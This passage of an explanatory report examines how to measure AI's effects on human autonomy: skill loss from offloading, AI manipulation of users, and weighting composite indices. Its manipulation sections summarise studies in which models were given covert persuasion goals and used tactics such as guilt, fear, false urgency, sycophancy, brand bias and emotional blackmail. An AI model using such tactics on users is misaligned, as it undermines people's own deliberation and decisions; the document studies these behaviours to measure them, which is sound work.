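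These unaided tests measure willingness as well as ability. Participants could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the comparison group skipped 11%. Among the problems they attempted, the AI group solved 71% and the comparison group 83%, so skipping accounts for some of the gap in overall solve rates but probably not all. Someone who can still do fractions but no longer bothers needs different help from someone who has forgotten how, and a single solve rate doesn't distinguish between them.

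Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of work, so they can't tell whether the loss would last until the next day. The largest longer-term study is Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, which covers 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and compares those who started using AI at different times. Adopting AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered monthly closed-book exam scores by 20% within six months. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

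The students, however, chose when to start using AI. A student who was losing interest in school might have turned to AI and done worse in exams for the same reason. The study's design can control for stable differences between students, but not for every change like this.

### Findings of no loss, and of gain

Other studies found no loss of unaided skill. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly chose 75 of 153 students on a mathematical proof course to get earlier access to an AI chatbot and homework feedback. After adjustment for earlier work, their homework scores were 2.56 points higher than those of the other students. On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the other students averaged 71.52, but the difference was not significant.

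A result like this doesn't establish that the AI did no harm, because a small trial can easily miss a modest loss. Trattner recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would matter. If that difference is 3 points, the researcher should claim equivalence only when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3.

There is also evidence that AI can improve unaided performance. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes whose instructors had built AI into their teaching with classes that had no such tools. On exams taken without AI, typically with pen and paper, the AI classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% CI 0.06 to 0.59), or about 5 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 15. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial compared teaching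 with AI to usual practice rather than to a complete absence of AI.

In medicine, the results conflict. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which the International AI Safety Report cites, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

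But every centre introduced AI, so the study had no comparison group. Other changes over those months, such as in workload, could have contributed to the loss it measured.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. Across 4,712 matched patients over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. This is good evidence against a large absolute loss of unaided skill at that centre. It doesn't rule out a loss relative to a comparison group, because the centre's doctors might have improved faster if it had never installed AI.

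### Running the test properly

The comparison group has to work without AI, which is hard to enforce. Shen and Tamkin ran two pilot studies on one recruitment platform and found that 35% of participants broke the rules against using AI in the first, and about 25% did in the second despite explicit warnings. They then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. If a third of Dana's comparison group had secretly used a chatbot and lost as much skill as she did, a true loss of 15 points would look like 10.

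The test tasks should also be new to everyone, so that people can't pass by remembering answers. Trattner suggests testing people 7 to 14 days after practice, with longer follow-ups for tools used at work or school. A test given as soon as the AI is removed may also measure surprise or annoyance that would fade by the next morning.

Teachers already have the marks they need to compare homework done with AI to exams done without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found a substantial gap between the two but does not attribute it to AI, because assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing.

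### Measuring how much work people hand over

Access to AI is a poor measure of offloading. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), random assignment to AI access raised students' use of ChatGPT by 60.2 percentage points, but they most often wanted it to explain a concept. A student who asks for an explanation may think more than one who never asks.

Counting requests for help isn't much better. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and cost a small part of the participant's bonus, and the price varied between groups.

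All three groups got faster with practice between the two unaided rounds. Participants without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. Cheap help therefore reduced the improvement by 0.63 objects per minute compared with no AI, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test).

The share of time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much their skill grew, but the number of requests did not once the researchers controlled for initial ability and independent effort. People also did worse later on their own than their performance with AI suggested.

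The programming experiment suggests the same thing. Four programmers had the assistant write their code, pasted it in and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write their code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. Both groups would get the same offloading score from a log of AI-written lines. The groups are far too small to give reliable averages, and the programmers chose how to work, so the better ones may have asked more questions. But the losses in the Chinese data were also concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it. Strömberg and colleagues found only small losses among those who spent about as long on it as non-users.

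A good indicator of offloading should therefore record which steps the AI did and whether the person attempted them first. The share of episodes that someone takes to an AI system is better seen as a measure of exposure than as the rough measure of dependence that Wang and colleagues propose.

### Component, cause or effect

If a researcher defines autonomy erosion to include any habit of letting AI do one's thinking, offloading is a component of it, and a composite score can add offloading to lost skill. Dana's score would then rise on the day she started delegating her writing to AI, before she had lost any skill, and no test of her writing could prove the score wrong.

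If erosion means lost ability, offloading is a possible cause of it. In a causal-formative model, offloading's weight γ would be the amount of skill lost with each extra unit of offloading, and the unaided tests would be the reflective measures. By Rhemtulla and colleagues' argument, the score should then come from those tests, and offloading should only help to explain it. The randomised trials support treating some kinds of offloading as a cause, since giving people a tool that supplied answers lowered their unaided scores.

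Offloading may also be an effect of lost skill. Someone who can no longer write alone will hand over more writing to a chatbot, so a reflective model could treat offloading as a symptom of dependence, alongside unease during outages. To check, a researcher could teach such a person to write unaided again, leave their chatbot in place, and see whether they delegate less. If they do, their offloading was at least partly an effect of lost skill, though it may also have contributed to the loss.

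Some studies assign offloading two roles. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses* describes repeated offloading as promoting dependence, but also dependence as a maladaptive form of offloading. If dependence is a kind of offloading, a correlation between them is not evidence that one causes the other.

### Offloading across different tasks

A reflective model of offloading predicts that people who hand over one task to software will tend to hand over others. There is little reason to expect that pattern across navigation, arithmetic and moral decisions. A courier in an unfamiliar city may follow a navigation app all day but add up her takings in her head and never ask a chatbot whether to forgive her brother. An accountant who has lived in one town for forty years may find his way around without an app, yet use a spreadsheet for arithmetic and ask a chatbot for moral advice.

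Expertise could even make the correlations negative. In a theoretical paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) expect experts to give up their autonomy more slowly in their own field but perhaps faster outside it, where they are less able to judge the AI's advice.

If the average correlation among the three kinds of offloading were 0.05, Cronbach's alpha would be only about 0.14, and a researcher using a reflective model would conclude that the items were bad. But the courier may still be losing her sense of direction. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which people who had relied more on GPS over their lives had poorer spatial memory when navigating unaided. The courier's mental arithmetic would not make up for poorer spatial memory.

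Within a single task, a reflective model is much more plausible, because someone who understands fractions should tend to solve most fraction problems. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions partly by checking that each correlated with the total score, which is a sensible way to build a reflective measure.

Even then, AI can affect indicators of the same skill differently. Wu and colleagues treat accuracy and speed as signs of a single underlying ability. But in the final round of puzzles, accuracy was about the same in every group, while people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI. A single ability score would not show that only speed had suffered.

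An overall metric of lost skill could measure each skill with a reflective test and combine the scores into a composite. It would need a comparison group's score for each skill, because people improve at different rates in different tasks.

### When handing over a task is appropriate

Worries about lost skill are older than AI. Plato has Socrates warn that writing will make people forgetful, and calculators later raised similar fears. Margondai and colleagues think AI differs from these earlier tools in three ways. It can replace judgement, whereas a calculator replaces only arithmetic. Companies often design AI to keep people using it. It can also adapt to its users as they practise less, though this doesn't apply to systems that store nothing about their users. These differences are good reasons to look for a loss of skill, but they don't show that one has occurred.

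Whether losing a skill matters depends on what it is used for. Remembering the exact syntax of a function is becoming less useful to programmers, as Shen and Tamkin note, but people who check AI-written code still have to read it, find its errors and understand the concepts behind it. Liu and colleagues point out that students need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even if a calculator can do the arithmetic. Pilots also need to be able to fly manually in case the automation fails.

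The colonoscopy results are a harder case. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre notes that AI still finds more cancers overall, so one might ask "who cares" if doctors get worse without it. The same expert answers that a biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. If a hospital relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, it needs to know how well they perform unaided.

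A developer could avoid some of these judgements by counting only offloading that the user would not endorse. This fits Wang and colleagues' account of autonomy, which requires that goals and final decisions stay under the user's direction but allows people to rely on AI by choice. A novelist who lets a chatbot fill in her tax forms, and is glad never to do them herself, has lost little control over her life.

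However, endorsement is an unreliable test. Margondai and colleagues predict that people may eventually experience dependence as a preference, so those who have lost the most could be the most content. People may also endorse a trade without knowing what they are giving up, as the overoptimistic mathematics students might have done. Researchers can partly fix this by showing people their unaided results before asking whether they endorse the trade. Once Dana sees her results, she may be appalled that she writes at 50 alone, or she may be happy with that because she can write at 80 with help.

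Counting only offloading whose effects people cannot reverse would exclude too much, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Margondai and colleagues accept that relearning is faster, but add that in medicine or aviation the delay can itself be the failure, since the skill is missing when someone needs it. Relearning also doesn't help people who never acquired the skill, such as a programmer who has only ever pasted in code for Trio.

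A metric should treat imposed and chosen offloading differently. If an employer hands a pharmacist's dosing decisions to software against her wishes, that offloading is a component of erosion even if she keeps her skill. Dana is still free to write her own messages, so her delegation should count only to the extent that she loses ability, which the unaided test measures directly. A measured loss still counts if she approves, although her approval may be a good reason for others not to interfere.

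Recovery time can then separately measure how serious the loss is. If Dana needs two hours of practice to get back to 65 and a colleague with the same scores needs two hundred, both have lost 15 points, but the colleague's loss is much harder to repair.

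## Measuring manipulation

A writing test can detect Dana's lost skill without any record of what the chatbot did. But manipulation is a relation between what a system does and what happens to a person, so researchers need evidence of both to measure it. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells Dana and her neighbour that a phone contract will cost more after midnight. Dana signs up, but her neighbour doesn't. A count of the assistant's tactics shows two identical attempts, although only one worked. A questionnaire might miss the manipulation, because Dana thinks she got a bargain.

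People's own reports miss a lot of manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI assistant that used scripted manipulative tactics. Participants could flag messages they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a message that actually was. When the tactic was sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement), they followed the assistant's recommendation 77.0% of the time and flagged the tactic 4.0% of the time. One kind of warning reduced how often people followed manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, but did not make them flag significantly more. A scale based on what people said they had noticed would have missed that improvement.

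Most benchmarks have the opposite gap, in that they record what a model does but not whether it would change anyone's mind. *DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), uses 660 prompts designed to elicit six manipulative patterns and records how often a model produces them. Kowal, Timm and colleagues, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, record whether a model agrees to argue for harmful positions, and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. The value manipulation test in HumanAgencyBench has the same gap. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave the link between their behavioural metrics and users' eventual outcomes to future research.

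### Attempts and effects in 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and measures both propensity and efficacy. *Propensity* is how often a model tries to manipulate, measured as the share of its responses that contain at least one of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on their perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. *Efficacy* is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a baseline. The paper calls this "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments in the same conversation may have caused some of the change.

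The 10,101 participants took part in nine studies, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three domains. In public policy, they considered a proposal such as reforming farm subsidies. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one safer.

All participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read static cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them in a particular direction. Under "explicit steering", its instructions also included using manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", its instructions contained only the goal and a ban on deceiving or inventing misinformation.

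The scoring depended on where people started. Those who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards had a *belief flip* if they crossed the midpoint of 50. Those who began on the same side, or at exactly 50, had a *strengthened belief* if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 and whose model argued for support would have to reach 80.

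Participants also had two chances to act. They could make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to consult an adviser, and they could give up or risk part of a bonus payment. Participants learned afterwards that the organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The table converts the published counts, combined across countries, into percentages.

| Domain and outcome | Static cards | AI with covert goal only | AI with covert goal and instructed tactics |
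|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

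In public policy, both versions of the AI changed beliefs significantly more than the cards did and led more people to sign petitions, but the differences in donations were not significant. In finance, both versions had larger effects than the cards on the belief and money measures. In health, the AI with only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did, and only the explicitly steered AI flipped more beliefs than the cards. No experimental condition in health had a significant effect on behaviour.

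### Whether more attempts brought more success

The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the two conditions did not differ significantly in belief flips (49% against 46%) or strengthened beliefs (56% against 55%).

The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether models that attempt manipulation more often also succeed more. Instructing the model to manipulate did sometimes make it more successful, as with strengthened beliefs in finance and flipped beliefs in health. But without cue counts for those domains, nobody knows how much more often it attempted manipulation there.

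Individual cues also correlated with belief change in different directions. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations within conversations, so the appeals to fear may have put people off, or the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

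Errors in the cue counts may also have hidden part of the link. A language model counted the cues. It was 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but on a harder set it matched ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. The experts agreed with the language model more than with those raters, but even that agreement was weak, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

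Other experiments make it less likely that the result is an artifact of the cue counts. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden harmful aim, or one with the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden aim alone and 41.5% with the tactics added. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) studied models talking to other models and found that instructing a model to manipulate did not consistently make it more persuasive, though the instruction named no particular tactic.

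### Why the two rates should not be added

A reflective model of manipulation would treat attempts and successes as two effects of one trait, so whatever raised the trait should raise both. The policy results don't fit that prediction well. Success also depends on the listener and the topic, which are not properties of the AI.

A developer could build a composite instead, and might simply add the two rates. Suppose model A manipulates in 20% of its conversations and succeeds in 5% of those, while model B manipulates in 4% and succeeds in 25% of those. The share of all conversations in which manipulation has an effect is the product of the two rates:

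Model A: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01
Model B: 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01

Models A and B each produce an effect in 1% of conversations, but their sums are 25 and 29. A model that tried to manipulate people in half of its conversations but never changed anyone's mind would score 50, the worst of the three.

Choosing different weights wouldn't fix this, because how much one rate matters depends on the other. One more percentage point of attempts adds 0.05 points of effects for model A but 0.25 for model B, so any fixed weight on attempts is wrong for at least one of them.

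The developer should also multiply the attempt rate by the success rate within each domain before averaging across domains. Suppose half of a model's conversations are about finance, where it attempts manipulation in 30% of conversations and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. The other half are about health, where it attempts manipulation in 2% of conversations and never succeeds. The true share of conversations with an effect is 3%, the average of 6% and 0%. Averaging the attempt rates (16%) and the success rates (10%) before multiplying would give 1.6%.

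The product measures harm that results from manipulation, which is also the main concern of some legal bans. Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt is harmful in itself because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate, and they call this process harm, as opposed to outcome harm. On that view, the model that manipulates in half of its conversations and always fails is the worst of the three, although its product is zero. A developer who cares about both kinds of harm should publish the attempt rate next to the product. The attempt rate is also easier to measure before a release, because measuring it doesn't require changing anyone's mind.

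### What counts as success

The success rates for models A and B count every change of mind as an effect of manipulation, but people often follow an adviser's suggestion without being manipulated. Suppose honest advice would have produced the same change in 3% of the conversations where model A manipulated and in 5% of those where model B did. Manipulation then made the difference in 0.20 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.4% of A's conversations and 0.04 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.8% of B's, so the models no longer tie, and B's manipulation changes minds twice as often as A's.

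The 77.0% of people who followed sycophantic recommendations should also be compared with the share who follow honest advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared different warnings with no warning, but didn't compare manipulative advice with honest advice. They cite a trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice after one twenty-minute conversation, so ordinary compliance may account for much of the 77.0%.

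Static information cards are a useful baseline, but the AI's measured effect depends on how persuasive the cards are. With explicit steering, Gemini 3 Pro strengthened beliefs in 59% of eligible participants in health and 49% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome with the AI by the odds with the cards. The ratio is (316/328) / (99/489) = 4.76 in finance but only 1.04 in health, because the health cards alone strengthened 58% of beliefs. The researchers suggest that people may have found the health cards more appealing because they looked like focus group reviews, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. The conclusion that the AI was least effective in health therefore partly reflects how persuasive the health cards were.

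Comparing a chatbot with cards also can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of conversation. A chatbot that answers questions about two investment funds may change people's minds by helping them understand the funds. To isolate manipulation, a study would need the same model to argue for the same side openly and honestly. The non-explicit steering condition came close, but the model still had a covert goal and sometimes used the cues.

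Some changes of mind are improvements, too. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a good healthcare decision with one that frightens them into a bad one. Both would score as persuasive. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional dilemmas, users of the neutral assistant switched to the best option in 28.2% of cases and to a harmful one in 12.8%. For the manipulative assistant given only a hidden aim, the figures were 11.7% and 42.3%. A metric that counted every switch would score the neutral assistant at 41% and the manipulative one at 54%, making them look far more alike than they were.

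*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), found that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them. The size of a belief change is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the researcher also knows its direction.

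The direction of a change is easy to score when the topic is a false conspiracy theory or a scenario designed to have a best option. It is much harder to score on a topic like farm subsidies, where informed people disagree. In that case, a researcher has to judge the change by how it came about, which again requires evidence from both sides of the conversation.

### Whether the tactics form one factor

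Even if a developer measures only attempts, the separate tactics may not reflect one tendency to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list that includes tactics as different as charming someone, exaggerating an option's advantages and making a person feel guilty. Under a reflective model, AI models prone to one of these tactics would also be prone to the others.

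*DarkBench*, which tested 14 older models from five companies, gives this prediction limited support. In the rates Kran and colleagues published, sycophancy correlates at about 0.84 with anthropomorphism (a chatbot presenting itself as a person). But brand bias (favouring the developer's own products) correlates at about −0.49 with sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while rewording it). The average correlation among the six patterns is about 0.20, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60. Claude 3 Opus was sycophantic in 1% of the sycophancy tests but tried to build a friendship with the user in 84% of the tests for that pattern. Models from the same company also behave alike, so the 14 models provide less evidence than 14 independent cases would.

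*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found even less consistency between tasks. It ranked six frontier models by how much they manipulated in bargaining, debate, a game about sharing a common fund, sales, and a hiring-style committee. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. The model that manipulated most in debate manipulated least in sales.

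With only six models, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so none of the ten is strong evidence on its own. The tasks also differ in that the sales score counts attempts to mislead (misleading and false answers), while the debate score measures an effect (how far the model shifted the beliefs of AI jurors). Some of the inconsistency may therefore arise because attempts to manipulate don't always succeed. Still, a developer who tested a model only in debates would have little basis for predicting how it would sell a defective product.

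The best evidence for a single score comes from *CogManip*, by Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026). They had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, and an AI judge rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics. The sum of the ratings correlated at about −0.89 with the user's resistance, so more manipulation went with more success. But the user was a language model, and averaging 200 conversations into each data point removed most of the noise that would normally weaken the correlation. Simulated users may also draw out different behaviour than real ones do. In the Google DeepMind study, explicitly steered responses contained cues 64.5% of the time with simulated participants, about twice the rate with real participants.

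A high correlation for the total doesn't make the tactics interchangeable. Each extra point of faked authority went with a fall of 0.126 in resistance, measured from 0 to 1, while each extra point of "tactical deception" went with a fall of only 0.010. Faked authority, the more harmful tactic, was also much rarer. A plain sum weights the two equally, so a model can have a high total mainly because it often uses tactics that have little effect.

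Yue and colleagues also changed the models' instructions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependency and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its scores for obfuscation and tactical deception rose. When they told it to pursue an outcome such as steering the user's choice, its score for emotional blackmail rose and its score for fabrication fell. If one underlying tendency caused all these behaviors, the scores should have moved in the same direction. The researchers suggest that the increases under the first instruction may just reflect cautious phrasing, in which case some of the items don't measure manipulation well.

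Some evidence supports a reflective construct. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that sycophancy correlated at 0.40 with factual failures and 0.36 with failures to refuse. The audit describes these as a single failure of "social compliance". A reflective scale might suit that narrower construct, since a model that goes along with whatever its user wants will tend to flatter, accept false premises and agree to bad requests. Such a scale would miss a model that politely disagrees with its user and then recommends its developer's own products.

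## Weighting and combining the indicators

A composite can cover both flattery and brand bias, because its indicators don't need to correlate. But its developer has to decide how much each indicator counts, and whether a good result on one makes up for a bad result on another. Builders of national indices of development, innovation and wellbeing have faced these decisions for decades. Their standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In several of its ten steps, the developer makes the indicators point in the same direction, puts them on a common scale, weights them, combines them into one number, and then tests how much the result depends on those choices.

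### HumanAgencyBench as an example

The six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench are asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each one, Sturgeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 candidate messages from simulated users. They kept the 2,000 that the model rated best and picked 500 varied ones from those. They tested 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025.

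OpenAI's o3 graded the replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting points for listed faults. When a student asks for guidance but not the answer, a reply loses 7 points for giving the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions, so a reply with both faults gets the minimum score of 0. These deductions are weights too, but they aren't visible in the final percentages.

To check the grading, the researchers had three other language models repeat it for the first 20 models. Agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also had 468 people assess 900 replies. o3 agreed with the average human score more closely (0.58) than a typical person agreed with the average of the other people (0.32), though the human consensus was weak.

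Sturgeon and colleagues discourage anyone from treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to be maximised. Their results show why. Anthropic's models average 25.1% on avoiding value manipulation and 59.5% on deferring important decisions. For xAI's models the figures are 52.0% and 17.8%. Suppose a composite uses only these two behaviours and gives deferring decisions a weight of w:

Anthropic: 25.1(1 − w) + 59.5w = 25.1 + 34.4w
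xAI: 52.0(1 − w) + 17.8w = 52.0 − 34.2w

At equal weights, Anthropic leads xAI by 42.3 to 34.9. The two are level when w, the weight on deferring decisions, is 26.9/68.6, or about 0.39, and xAI leads at any lower weight. At a weight of 0.3, for example, xAI leads by 41.7 to 35.4.

Developers can reasonably weight the tests of value manipulation differently. These tests involve users deciding whether to give up something like money for an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes. One developer may find these cases trivial compared with a user asking a chatbot whether to quit their job. Another may think autonomy requires respecting harmless preferences, even those one finds silly.

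### Signs and scales

Before combining the indicators, the developer has to score them all in the same direction. In HumanAgencyBench, a higher percentage always means more support for agency. A metric that measures users usually needs some indicators reversed. For example, a high score on an unaided writing test indicates more autonomy, while a high score on a dependence questionnaire indicates less, so one of the two has to be reversed.

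For some indicators, neither a higher nor a lower value is always better. A chatbot that never asks a clarifying question will often guess wrong, but five questions before a restaurant suggestion are tiresome, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a quick guess. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how to transform such an indicator so that its score peaks at a middle value and falls on either side.

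The units also affect the combined score, since weekly hours of offloading can outweigh a five-point rating of emotional reliance. If three uncorrelated indicators have equal weights and standard deviations of 2, 10 and 25, they contribute about 0.5%, 14% and 86% of the variance of their sum.

Standardising the indicators would give each of these three a third of the variance. Another remedy is min-max scaling, which sets the lowest observed value to 0 and the highest to 1. Both methods make a person's score depend on who else is in the sample, so it can change even when that person's own indicator values stay the same.

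In HumanAgencyBench, the five developers' average scores for avoiding value manipulation range from Anthropic's 25.1% to Meta's 56.2%, so min-max scaling gives Anthropic 0 and turns xAI's 52.0% into 0.86. On deferring decisions, Anthropic has the highest average and gets 1, while xAI has the lowest and gets 0. Anthropic still leads at equal weights, by 0.50 to 0.43, but the order now flips when the weight on deferring decisions falls below 0.46, instead of 0.39 before scaling. If Meta's models had been left out, xAI would have had the highest score on value manipulation, and the two companies would have tied at 0.50 at equal weights, even though their own models were the same.

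Fixed end points avoid this problem. A percentage of tests passed already has them, and the developer can choose a minimum and maximum for other indicators in advance and keep them from year to year. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that this also makes scores comparable over time. A metric of erosion can instead use distance from a reference, which is one of the options in the OECD handbook. The natural reference is the comparison group, so Dana's 15-point loss of writing skill would enter the score as 15 points, no matter how much everyone else in the sample had lost.

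### Why equal weights are not equal influence

Putting the indicators on one scale doesn't equalise their influence if they correlate. *Purely analytic composites*, by Beauducel and Kock (2026), sets out the reason. The variance of a weighted sum is

Var(Σ wᵢxᵢ) = Σ wᵢ²Var(xᵢ) + ΣΣ wᵢwⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the double sum covers every pair of different indicators. An indicator that correlates positively with the others therefore contributes more than its weight suggests, and one that correlates negatively with them contributes less.

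In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) compared the stated weights of indicators with their measured importance in six existing indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. They measured an indicator's importance by the correlation ratio, the share of an index's variance that the indicator accounts for on its own. (For a straight-line relationship, this equals the squared correlation.) The stated weights hardly ever matched the measured importance.

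HumanAgencyBench gives each of its six behaviours a nominal weight of one sixth, but they differ widely in how they correlate with the overall average. In the published scores for the 25 models, correcting misinformation correlates with the average at about 0.80, so it accounts for roughly 64% of the variance in that average. Avoiding value manipulation correlates at about −0.16, which means that models that did better on it tended to have slightly lower averages. A buyer who chose models by their average would, if anything, get more value manipulation.

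Beauducel and Kock propose a correction that multiplies the standardised indicators by the inverse of their correlation matrix before applying the weights. Each indicator's share of variance then matches what the developer intended. They see a use for this correction in investment funds.

In a measure of harm, the correction can give a harmful effect a negative weight. Suppose offloading and emotional reliance are uncorrelated, and unease during outages correlates 0.6 with each. To give the three equal influence, the correction sets their weights at about 1.43, 1.43 and −0.71. If a person then became more uneasy and nothing else changed, their erosion score would fall. Paruolo and colleagues allowed only weights of zero or more, and found that the correlations in the data often made the stated importance impossible to achieve.

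In a weighted sum, a weight sets a rate of exchange between indicators, as the OECD handbook points out, so it may be better to stop thinking of weights as measures of importance. If lost skill has a weight of 2 and offloading a weight of 1, one point of lost skill is as bad as two points of offloading. That is a judgement about harm, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how the indicators correlate in this year's data. If nobody in a sample relies on a chatbot for comfort, emotional reliance should have no influence on the ranking. The developer should still publish each indicator's correlation with the total, because users of the index will otherwise assume that equal weights mean equal influence.

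### Who sets the weights

The OECD handbook treats weights as essentially value judgements, whatever method the developer uses to set them. This includes equal weights, which may also reflect a lack of knowledge or agreement about what the weights should be.

The most common alternative is to have experts set the weights. For its index of fiscal advocacy, the OECD took advice from an expert group on both the variables and the weights. Expert weights suit a composite, and experts can judge severity, which frequencies don't measure. A psychiatrist may know that one conversation encouraging a delusion is worse than fifty flattering ones. But experts in different fields will disagree, and an average of their weights may represent nobody's view.

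The people affected can also set the weights, which again suits a composite. In multi-criteria mapping, which da Silva Vieira and colleagues review, interviewers ask each participant to weight every criterion and to give each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score. The results are ranges, and a wide range of weights for emotional reliance would show that people disagree about how much it matters. Participants can also rule out any option that falls below a threshold. The interviews are expensive and hard to repeat every year. Measuring autonomy adds another difficulty, because people who have come to depend on a chatbot may no longer mind and so give dependence a low weight.

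Weights based on predicted harm are the coefficients from a regression of some outcome, such as exam failure, on the indicators. Regression is the right approach for a causal-formative construct if the outcomes are direct measures of that construct. It also suits a composite whose only purpose is to predict one named outcome. It is a poor choice for a general index of autonomy because the weights depend on which outcome is chosen, and because it leaves out any loss of autonomy that has no measured consequence, such as a decision that someone else made for a user who never found out.

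Principal components analysis derives weights from the correlations among the indicators, giving the most weight to those that vary together. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues think these weights reflect what varies most rather than what matters most. In their example of ten invented countries, the environmental indicators correlated negatively with the social ones, so they received negative weights. A country with the worst carbon emissions and the worst material footprint ranked first. The method is reasonable for combining several questions about one facet, such as unease during outages, because under a reflective model the answers should move together. It shouldn't be used to set the weight of unease relative to lost skill.

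Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each case the weights that maximize its score. Developers might like it because Anthropic could put all its weight on deferring decisions, and Meta could put all of its weight on avoiding value manipulation. Under this method, the invented country with the worst life expectancy, education and income tied for first place.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

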